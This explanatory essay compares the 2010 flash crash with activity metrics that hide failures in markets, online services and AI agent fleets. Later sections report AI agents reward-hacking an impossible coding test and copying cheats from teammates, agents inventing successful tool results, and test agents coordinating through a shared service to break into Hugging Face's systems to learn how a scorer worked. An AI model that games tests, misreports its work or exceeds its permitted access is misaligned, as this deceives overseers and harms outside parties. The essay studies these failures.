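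Depth somewhat exaggerated the deterioration, and volume would have led a trader to expect an improvement. The study emphasises the first error and concludes that liquidity was still available at a rationally higher price. Its data support that conclusion, but they also show how poorly volume indicated liquidity. The cost of trading, averaged over four periods of the trading day, fell from 4.8 basis points in the week of 7 April to 2.2 two weeks later.

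Heavy trading continued in 2026, at first in calm markets. Share trading averaged a record $1.03 trillion a day in January, about 50 percent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *US Stock Turnover Tops $1 Trillion a Day Amid Trading Surge* (2026). The main index of expected share volatility averaged only 16.2 that month. An analyst quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said trading encourages more trading, because more liquidity makes it easier to get in and out of positions. This is the first of the three conditions as market professionals understand it, and the view is reasonable in a calm month.

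By early March, top-of-book depth in S&P 500 futures was at the 4th percentile of the past two years, according to Citadel Securities' *Liquidity Stress Building Beneath the Surface* (2026). Goldman Sachs (2026) also reported that volumes surged that month while S&P 500 liquidity declined. In April, average depth in US shares was 32 percent lower than in January 2025, although equal-weighted share indices had climbed to all-time highs, according to *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026) from Liquidnet, which runs trading venues for large investors. In the third quarter, displayed depth in the top 500 US stocks was at its lowest of the year, although volume for the year had averaged 19.1 billion shares a day, nearly 60 percent above 2024, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026).

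These figures are weaker evidence of lost liquidity than those from April 2025, because displayed depth covers only the orders that exchanges show. Off-exchange trading exceeded half of US share volume in July 2026, by Liquidnet's count, so some of the missing depth may have moved there. Firms such as Liquidnet also earn money by helping investors trade in difficult markets. But spreads also remained high, so the shift off exchanges probably doesn't explain everything.

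### Does thin depth only reflect volatility?

A common reply is that depth is low because high volatility makes market makers more cautious. CME Group calls the inverse relation between volatility and liquidity "evident and logical". If a thin book is the normal result of a volatile week, it may not signal a problem with the market.

The best evidence for this view is Fleming's weekly comparison of price impact and volatility for the five-year Treasury note since 2005. Liberty Street Economics reports that the weeks of 2025 fit the historical pattern. Treasury liquidity was poor in April, but no poorer than expected given the volatility.

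A rule of thumb in the CME study helps explain how this can happen when trading is heavy:

cost = spread + factor × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

Higher volume makes trading cheaper in this formula. If volume doubles and nothing else changes, the last term falls by 29 percent. But if volatility doubles as well, the term rises by 41 percent. Volatility often increases volume. For example, *US Treasury electronic trading hits two-year high as volumes surge* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that heightened volatility drove average daily trading in Treasuries in October 2026 to 27 percent above its level a year earlier. Trading can therefore be expensive in a busy market, even if volume itself lowers the cost.

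Between the weeks of 17 March and 7 April 2025, expected volatility in the E-mini rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level, while average daily volume rose by only 31 percent. The formula predicts a cost of 3.8 basis points for the week of 7 April. The actual cost was 4.8 basis points, about a quarter more, so volatility accounts for most of the increase in cost.

Dobrev and colleagues found that volatility on 7 and 9 April was unusually high even for days with so little depth. Their result is compatible with Fleming's, because they looked at single days and Fleming used weekly averages, which can hide a disruption of ten minutes. They also asked whether volatility was unusual given depth, while Fleming asked whether price impact was unusual given volatility.

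The reply is persuasive as a defence of the Treasury market, which did not break down. It is much less helpful to someone who has to sell that day, because the sale costs more whatever the cause. Even a normal relation between volatility and thin order books can include a dangerous feedback loop. When market makers offer less, each trade moves the price further, and the larger moves lead them to offer even less.

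April 2025 clearly meets the second condition, since volume rose as depth fell. There is little sign of the third. The studies of that month do not identify a large seller that sped up because volume had risen. The absence of such a seller may be one reason such thin markets recovered.

### Language-model traders in a simulated crash

AI agents that use language models have started trading for the public. By September 2026, Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published that month, simulated how such agents might behave in a crash they did not start.

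The first experiment tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model saw a series of market snapshots showing recent prices and its holding of 300 shares, and had to buy, sell or hold. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had dropped 6 percent in five minutes and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it had a loss.

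They then simulated an hour of trading in one asset with a constant true value of $100. Every second, the price moved according to the price impact formula, plus random noise. Value traders bought below $100 and sold above it, trading more as the gap widened. Price impact started at $0.0004 per share and rose up to fivefold as recent volatility increased, because liquidity had thinned this way in 2010. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, using the probabilities measured for its model. An agent that decided to sell sold all its shares in one order.

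A program sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, a shock about the size of the flash crash. On its own, the sale lowered the price by 9.2 percent, and the price recovered within minutes. The table gives the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs without an attacker.

| Number of agents | DeepSeek | Gemini | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 23.7% | 11.6% | 9.2% |

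The result depends heavily on the model. The much-quoted rise from 9.2 to 17.3 percent occurred with DeepSeek agents, while Luna's agents made no difference. DeepSeek agents also worsened a gentler shock. When a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the market lost 2.6 percent without agents and 6.7 percent with 400 of them.

The 400 agents began with a total of 120,000 shares, a little over half of what the larger program sold, yet they nearly doubled the fall in price. Much of this effect came from timing, because the agents sold after the price had dropped, when price impact was high and the value traders were still absorbing the program's sales. In one run, the agents' orders arrived near the end of the program and pushed the price from about $91 to $82.

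The researchers changed one setting at a time, again with 400 DeepSeek agents. When price impact no longer rose with volatility, the fall was 13.4 percent, so the thinning market accounted for almost half of the extra damage the agents did. When the agents decided faster, once every minute, the fall grew to 35.9 percent, because they sold into it sooner and left value traders less time to absorb the sales.

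Spreading the orders out reduced the fall to 13.3 percent when each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, and to 11.2 percent when each split its sale into four orders. When the agents were divided equally among the three models, the fall was 12.8 percent, largely because the third that used Luna did not sell. Using different models might help less in practice. The paper cites research on more than 350 language models which found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

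The simulation shows how language-model traders could deepen a crash, but not how likely they are to do so. All its agents hold the same stock, in a market about as deep as a thinly traded share's. Its value traders always know that the asset is worth $100, whereas buyers in a real crash can't be sure whether bad news has lowered an asset's value. The simulation also has no related markets through which arbitrageurs could bring in other buyers. Sampling error is a smaller concern. Each decision probability came from only nine answers, but when the researchers resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8 and 18.1 percent.

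The simulation also does not test whether volume misleads AI traders. The snapshots contained no volume figures, and no intermediaries passed shares back and forth. The agents reacted to prices and to their own losses. Price impact rose under stress by assumption, so the result is evidence about the consequences of a thin market, not about why markets become thin.

### When a disturbance spreads

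A branching process is a standard mathematical model of a cascade, and researchers also use it for epidemics. Each event triggers a random number of further events, with an average of *R*. The outcome depends on whether *R* is above or below 1:

- If *R* is below 1, the disturbance dies out. One event leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) events in total, including itself.
- If *R* is above 1, the disturbance may still die out by chance, but it can also keep growing until few agents are left to affect.

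For a fault that spreads through messages, *R* is the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that each one picks up the fault. With ten readers, *R* reaches the threshold of 1 when that chance is 10 percent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* applies a branching-process model to compromised agents and concludes that one of them could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if all the agents used the most resistant frontier model in the tests the paper draws on.

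The same idea can describe selling that spreads through prices:

R = price impact × shares per sale × further sellers per dollar of price fall

In the simulation, price impact starts at $0.0004 per share and each agent holds 300 shares, so one agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents. If every dollar of decline leads another five agents to sell, *R* is 0.6, and one sale results in an average of 2.5 sales, including the first. If stress multiplies price impact by five, *R* rises to 3 and the selling can spread through the whole population, even though the agents react to a given fall as before. This calculation leaves out the value traders, whose buying would slow the spread.

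The formula does not include volume. A rise in volume could come from a cascade that is about to spread or from one that will soon die out. Whether a cascade spreads depends on price impact and on how many other agents are close to selling. The model of the 2010 volume loop has a similar threshold, above which volume keeps growing.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers gave each agent an automatic order to sell everything after a 3 percent loss. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half in a runaway cascade. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3 percent limit, and their sales did the same to the next group.

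However, a simple branching process assumes that agents respond independently, and agents that share a model and a price feed do not. Hundreds can sell in response to the same initial shock without setting one another off. In the 2010-sized crash, the outside program alone pushed the price low enough to make many DeepSeek agents sell. An *R* below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway cascade, but it wouldn't protect a thin market from many agents selling at once.

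## Busy services that finish little useful work

Overloaded online services can fail in a way that closely resembles the flash crash. A service's throughput is the rate at which it processes requests of any kind, and its goodput is the rate at which it completes useful work. Normally the two are almost equal, because someone is still waiting for nearly every answer. Under overload, throughput can reach its maximum while goodput falls to almost nothing.

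Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how this happens in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*. A short fault or a spike in demand creates a queue. Clients, the programs that send the requests, give up waiting and send new ones. The service keeps answering the old requests at full speed, but no client is waiting for those answers. It can stay in this state indefinitely, even under a load it handled easily the day before. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone.

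### How a retry storm sustains itself

Most clients resend a request if no answer arrives in time. Retries work well against brief faults, but they add load just when a service is slow. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied how this and similar mechanisms turn short faults into long outages. In their example, a service that can process 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Retries then raise the load to 1,400, and the overload remains after capacity returns to 1,000.

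| Stage | Requests arriving per second | Capacity | Throughput | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| During the fault, after retries build up | 1,400 | 600 | 600 | near 0 |
| After the fault | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |

The arrivals and capacities come from the example. The last two columns are based on the assumption that the service answers requests in order and that clients ignore late answers. If so, throughput after the fault is 43 percent higher than on a normal day, but almost none of it is useful.

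The overload can start within seconds. When 700 requests arrive each second and the service processes 600, the queue grows by 100 a second. Six seconds into the fault, 600 requests are waiting and a new one has to wait a full second, so clients that retry after one second begin to do so.

The service can recover without help only if:

load × (1 + retries per request) < capacity

A service with a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 700 can handle fewer than 0.43 retries per request. If each request leads to one retry, the highest safe load is 500. At 700, an operator would see 30 percent of capacity to spare, but any fault long enough to start the retries could overload the service.

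Retries are circular activity, since the same work passes through the service repeatedly. The example also meets the first two conditions for a true analogue of the flash crash, because throughput and goodput normally move together and stress can raise throughput while destroying goodput.

The third condition, that a decision relies on the activity figure, holds less directly here. Clients retry because an answer is missing, whereas the selling program of 2010 sped up because volume had risen. But people also decide how many retries to allow, and Brooker points out that a day-to-day error rate can mislead them. Suppose 1 percent of requests fail at random. Allowing one retry cuts failures to 0.01 percent and adds only 1 percent to the load, which looks well worth it. The added load becomes a problem only in a slowdown, when nearly every first attempt fails and the same rule doubles the load.

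### What outage reports and simulations add

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These failures most often caused outages of four to ten hours. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration changes, triggered about 45 percent of the failures, and load spikes triggered about 35 percent. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures.

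The 22 cases make up less than 4 percent of the more than 600 reports. That share is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because companies choose which incidents to publish and engineers describe the same pattern under many names, including "persistent congestion" and "death spirals".

Some of these failures involve no retries. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues overloaded a program that regularly pauses to clear unused data from memory. A longer queue filled more memory, which caused more pauses, which made the queue even longer. Even an aggressive cut in incoming work did not reduce the pauses. The safety margin can be defined as the size of the smallest disturbance that causes the service to fail. It shrank as load rose and grew when the researchers raised the memory limit from 256 to 384 megabytes.

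Researchers have more recently tried to calculate this margin in advance. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) focuses on which combinations of queue size, arrival rate, service rate and retry policy make retry storms possible. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites the RetryGuard study, which reports that default retry settings can raise a service's resource use to more than ten times its normal level.

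In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. Clients retry every four steps until they get an answer. During a small surge in demand, goodput rose for a while, and the server recovered afterwards. After a larger surge, the backlog grew without limit and goodput collapsed.

By a rough calculation from these settings, a request waits more than four steps once about 140 others (4 × 35) are ahead of it. Every new request then leads to at least one retry, so the load rises from 30 per step to at least 60, far above capacity. Queue length is more informative than throughput, which looks much the same on either side of this threshold because the server is fully busy in both cases.

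Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is a symptom of an interaction between parts that each behave sensibly alone. The client retries until it gets an answer and the server answers whatever arrives, but together they keep the queue full. This explanation leads to gentler remedies than turning users away or restarting the service. In their analysis, lengthening the wait after each retry prevents the failure, and so does having the server answer original requests before retries.

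They also warn that some metastable failures do not show up in goodput. On a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

### What operators of AI agents watch

Companies that run AI agents use most of the same dashboards as other online services, which show request counts, response times and error rates. They also count tasks closed and tokens used (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) lists response time, token use and completed traces (records of an agent's steps) among the standard measures on commercial monitoring platforms. Many of these platforms can also use a language model to judge the quality of answers, so operators aren't limited to simple counts.

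According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that draw on several companies' models, monitoring usually counts a request as successful if the server returns HTTP 200, the standard web code for a completed request, within the time limit. This rule is reasonable for a web page that either loads or doesn't, but weak for a long conversation with a model, because a fault can corrupt the conversation history and the server will still return a well-formed answer on time.

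### Loops that multiply calls and tokens

Agents retry too, and their retries can do more damage than a web client's. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, found that retries help with temporary faults but waste the budget when the cause is permanent, such as a missing file. Mentions of timeouts increased in the configuration designed to help the agent recover. Long delays can also push an agent to rush its final answer and check it less.

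A failed attempt also stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step, and can make the next attempt worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this effect mathematically, and in its model, clearing the context before a retry always reduces the number of attempts needed. The paper cites a Datadog survey that found errors in 5 percent of model calls. If those errors were independent, a task with 20 calls would have a 64 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰), so a fleet of agents that handles long tasks would retry often.

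Some retries repeat work that has already succeeded. An agent might issue a refund, lose the confirmation because of a network fault, and issue the refund again. The dashboard could then show two successful payments and one closed task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents under such faults and found that agents that simply retried often repeated completed actions, especially when faults were frequent. Repeats were less common when software checked whether the action had gone through before retrying.

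In the extreme case, an agent never stops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that reads the code of AI agents and looks for loops without an effective limit, which can come from retries, repeated tool calls, or agents that hand work to one another. It flagged 74 possible faults in 6,549 code repositories. The researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

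One project, Bisheng, called a model again whenever its response included a web search call, with no limit on the number of rounds. After each search, the code added more text to the conversation and sent all of it back, so total token use grew much faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, 10 rounds process 55,000 tokens and 100 rounds process about 5 million. Every call can succeed, so the error rate can stay low while requests and tokens climb.

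These loops fit the second condition well because they raise activity and use capacity that other users need. They are also easier to notice than a thin order book because they slow tasks and raise bills. The danger is greatest where managers read token use as a sign of demand or productivity. Hou and colleagues examined code rather than running services, so their results don't show how often such loops run out of control or whether anyone mistakes them for real work. The 47 projects are less than 1 percent of those scanned, but the program could find only loops visible in the code, and the researchers don't estimate how many it missed.

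### Wrong answers that count as completed tasks

An agent can also finish on time, at normal cost, with the wrong answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples from agents that query databases. A query can run without errors but group sales by the wrong category. An agent can say it left out trial accounts when its query included them. A medical analysis can select patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. In each case, the user receives a plausible number and the dashboard records a completed task.

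Such failures seem to be common in tests. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, found that about 75 percent of failures produced no explicit error and were found only when someone inspected the output. These failures occurred on test tasks that had a correct answer for comparison, which operators of live services often lack.

*AgentCheck* (2026) measured how well agents cope when their tools return bad data. It gave five agents the same 120 scenarios. All five did worst on the 40 in which data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or missing but there was no error code.

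| Agent's model | Silent data faults handled | Other scenarios handled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (best overall) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Llama (worst overall) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

In one scenario, the researchers asked the five agents for India's current population and supplied a figure from the 2011 census. Three reported it as current. In another scenario, a tool refused access, and one of the weaker agents invented a successful result.

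Quality measures can miss problems too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a study by Pandey of seven ways agents fail in production. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the system's outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

Silent errors resemble the flash crash less closely than retry storms do. Silent errors leave the activity figures steady instead of driving them up, and none of these studies tested whether such errors become more frequent when a service is busy. Because of silent errors, an operator cannot calculate goodput from the number of completed tasks. The operator of a web service can at least count the answers that arrived before clients gave up, but the operator of an agent service has to check which answers were right.

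### Averages that hide a failing agent

Operators of large fleets mostly see totals and averages, which can hide problems in one part of the fleet. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes several versions of this problem in a taxonomy of 193 threats. In one, several agents share a message queue, and the number of messages processed per second may look excellent even though many are malformed or contain text that an attacker has planted. Every agent that draws on the queue then produces worse work without slowing down.

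The taxonomy lists this as a risk and does not measure it. Nguyen and colleagues prompted a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 threats, and a certified specialist in AI agents reviewed them for plausibility. The percentages in the entries are illustrations, and one of them is wrong as it stands. It imagines a change that improves nine agents by 5 percent and makes a tenth 95 percent worse, and concludes that the average would show an improvement. If the ten agents count equally, the average change is:

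(9 × 5 − 95) ÷ 10 = −5 percent

The dashboard would show a clear decline. An average can hide the loss only if the failing agent has little weight in it. If all the agents started from the same score and *w* is the failing agent's share of traffic, the average changes by 5 × (1 − *w*) − 95 × *w* percent.

| Failing agent's share of traffic | Change in the average |
|---|---|
| 1% | +4% |
| 2% | +3% |
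| 5% | 0 |
| 10% | −5% |

The concern is therefore sound for agents that handle less than 5 percent of traffic, and those agents may still do important work. A company might send 2 percent of its payments to a specialised agent because those payments are unusually large. Alerts have the same weakness. If an alarm sounds when more than 5 percent of all requests fail, an agent with 4 percent of the traffic could fail every time without setting it off, as long as the others rarely fail.

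Boston and colleagues similarly warn that an agent with a mean accuracy of 87 percent may be reliable on routine tasks and unpredictable on complex ones. For example, an agent that gets 95 percent of routine tasks right and 15 percent of complex ones would average 87 percent if one task in ten were complex. Auditors would care most about the complex tasks, but they could learn very little about them from the average.

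### Counting alerts and blocked requests

Operators also count what their safeguards do, and these counts need as much care as the number of tasks closed. Boston and colleagues built monitors for an early-stage AI system that checks company accounts, and tested them on invented financial documents. The system ran 220 times, and 100 of those runs contained one planted error each. One known fault was that the system read every document as an invoice. Another was that the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare, yet reported "pass" every time.

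The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules left 10,210 of them to automated tracking and sent 243 to people, which cut the number needing human attention by a factor of 43. But 220 of those 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which had counted hidden Mac files as missing documents. Only 23 reflected variation in the system's own behaviour.

The system detected none of the 100 planted errors. The monitors' findings looked the same whether or not a run contained an error, so neither the large total nor the small remainder measured how many errors went undetected. More than 10,000 of the findings came from a single monitor, which repeatedly recorded the effects of the invoice fault. The rules rated each of these findings as marginal, although together they pointed to a fault that affected every run.

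Boston and colleagues consider this a useful diagnosis, because a team must fix such basic faults before it can measure ordinary errors. That is a fair defence of early monitoring, but it does not show that automation can safely handle 98 percent of findings, because the routing followed severity levels that the designers had assigned in advance. The test also covered only one synthetic system that the researchers knew was defective.

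The same caution applies to guardrails, filters that allow or block the messages going into and out of an agent. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe one that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents within their intended jobs. They judge it by two error rates:

false-approved rate = messages wrongly approved ÷ all messages that the filter should block

false-blocked rate = messages wrongly blocked ÷ all messages that the filter should approve

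Measuring either kind of error requires people or some other trusted source to label the messages correctly. A count of allowed and blocked messages contains no such labels, so it can't reveal either one.

On a labelled benchmark, a generic filter wrongly approved 25.0 percent of the messages it should have blocked, while the best version of Uber's filter wrongly approved 4.7 percent. Both wrongly blocked about 3.7 percent of legitimate messages. If these rates held for 10,000 messages, of which 100 deserved blocking, the generic filter would let 25 of the 100 through and Uber's would let through about five. Yet the generic filter would block 4.4 percent of all messages and Uber's would block 4.6 percent, so the fivefold improvement would be barely visible on a dashboard of block rates.

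The block rate also depends on who uses the service. If the number of messages that deserved blocking doubled to 200, Uber's filter would block about 5.5 percent of all messages, even though it would be no better or worse than before. An operator could easily conclude that the filter had become stricter, when in fact twice as many harmful messages would be getting through.

### An agent service that looked healthy while failing

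The most detailed public record of such failures comes from a small system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while the automated indicators showed no problems.

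In one incident, a logging fault caused the system to save a web error page where it normally stored news. A language model read the error messages, wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and sent it to the owner as a routine digest. No alarm went off and every test passed. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", because the model turned an internal error into a convincing report. Three other incidents involved invented content, including software releases that did not exist.

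Other failures had more ordinary causes. One component could not find a file and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. Its log recorded the change, but nobody read the entry. The tests had passed because they used the same wrong file location as the code. A monitoring script stopped working for a week because of an unusual character in its input. Wu also found that 67 checks had been running on empty text for months, adding to the number of checks performed without checking anything.

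Wu also reviewed what the system's formal checks had contributed in 15 of the incidents. The checks had prevented none of these incidents, but Wu's updated versions could stop 87 percent of them from happening again in the same form. Passing more checks was therefore good evidence that old faults had not returned, but poor evidence that there were no new ones.

These figures come from one system, and Wu classified the incidents with the help of an AI assistant and without independent reviewers. Wu also selected only failures that the automated indicators had missed, so the study cannot show what share of all failures such indicators miss. It also omits failures that were still hidden when it ended. It does establish that a running agent service can pass thousands of tests while producing faulty output for weeks.

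A person found about 70 percent of the silent failures by looking at the system's output. This was possible because the assistant had a single owner, who read what it sent. A company whose agents complete thousands of tasks a day cannot rely on someone reading everything.

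## AI agents whose scores rise as cheating spreads

When agents produce more work than people can read, companies rely heavily on automated tests. An agent can pass a test without solving the problem, for example by writing code that just returns the answer the test expects. Researchers call exploiting flaws in the grading this way "reward hacking". If agents pick up these tricks from one another, the pass rate can rise while the amount of sound work falls.

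Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with agents built on six frontier models, and preregistered them by recording each design and planned analysis before starting. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

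### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem from the ImpossibleBench benchmark. One of the problem's visible tests expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, so agents that passed had almost always cheated.

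Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats appeared as successes and correct code as failures.

In several experiments, Vaid planted a real agent's cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time, such as the label, to see what made other agents copy it. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then checked the flags without knowing which group each agent was in. The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several experiments.

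| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem only, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid found that the main cause was a single sentence in the teams' instructions, under which any submission would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that read this sentence but had no teammates, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams with an empty record but without the sentence, only four cheated.

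A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models cheat most may depend on the setting.

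### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it

An accepted cheat could influence other agents because the label acts as permission or because the code shows them how to pass. Vaid's results support both explanations. Agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat if it was labelled as accepted, and many gave the acceptance as their reason. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which suggests that the code was useful to them regardless of the label.

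In the experiment with the AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so it caught more than 99 percent. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A team that tracked only the share of cheats caught would have thought its checking was nearly perfect, even though agents were cheating after seeing the rejected work, which gave the reviewer more cheats to catch.

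Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record both times. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32 percent.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

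Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent worked on one problem and could see six neighbours' unlabelled submissions from the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 honest agents that submitted correct code. The other 191 were free to cheat or not.

On one problem, 11 percent of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did so three rounds later. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On the other problem, none of the free agents cheated.

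The gap between 44 and 2 percent probably exaggerates the influence of neighbours. Eleven percent of 191 agents is about 21 per network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. So at least 15 agents per network cheated in the first round without a cheating neighbour, or about 8 percent of the agents that had none. The overall figure of 2 percent is probably lower because it includes the problem on which nobody cheated. Vaid's experiments with labels are stronger evidence that agents copy one another, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw in them.

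Watching honest agents fail may explain some of this early cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

### What a manager would see

Almost no honest code could pass in Vaid's experiments, so the pass rate was in effect the cheating rate. Most real tests are sound, and a pass rate there mixes honest work with cheating. As an illustration, suppose that honest agents pass 60 percent of their tasks and that cheats always pass. Then:

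reported pass rate = share cheating + 60% × (1 − share cheating)

| Share cheating | Reported pass rate | Honest passes, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2% | 61% | 59% |
| 30% | 72% | 42% |
| 44% | 78% | 34% |
| 94% | 98% | 4% |

If 44 percent of agents cheat, the manager sees the pass rate rise by 18 percentage points, while honest passes fall by 26 points. The 44 percent is the cheating rate among Vaid's agents with a cheating neighbour. The highest cheating rate across whole networks was 30 percent, which would still raise the reported pass rate by 12 points.

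The table assumes that agents cheat equally often on tasks they could have solved and tasks they could not. If they cheat only when they would otherwise fail, cheating on 30 percent of tasks would bring the reported pass rate to 90 percent and leave honest passes at 60 percent. The score would be even more misleading, but the system would be no less capable. Vaid's experiments cannot show which pattern is more realistic, because every task had a test that correct code failed.

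The closest parallel with the flash crash is a feedback loop in which the figure encourages the behaviour that raises it. In 2010, heavy trading made the fund company's program sell faster, which added to the trading. In Vaid's teams, a cheat that passed the tests received the label "accepted", which led other agents to cheat and pass too.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Vaid's agents were under pressure from a test they could not pass honestly, not from a heavy workload, so the experiments don't show whether agents cheat more when a system is busy. Unlike the flash crash, the agents' gaming of the tests is a plain case of Goodhart's law. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

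### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, in more detail, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

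The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of data. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

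The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some that were stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software to all of them. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, mostly about how to cheat. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

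The agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours, according to Redwood Research's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they believed the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the cheat was already enough to pass, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

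The agents influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it should not harm a real company without authorisation and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. Others refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence of spread than the 94 percent in Vaid's teams, because the agents on the board were not typical. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Messages from other agents may mainly have encouraged what these agents were already doing.

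### What OpenAI's figures could have revealed

The incident does not show agents fooling a monitor, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring of the models' reasoning for these tests. OpenAI confirms this, and Anderson describes the choice as intentional. The agents also ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from those products made agents up to 100 times less likely to attack outside systems, or even less.

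OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for.

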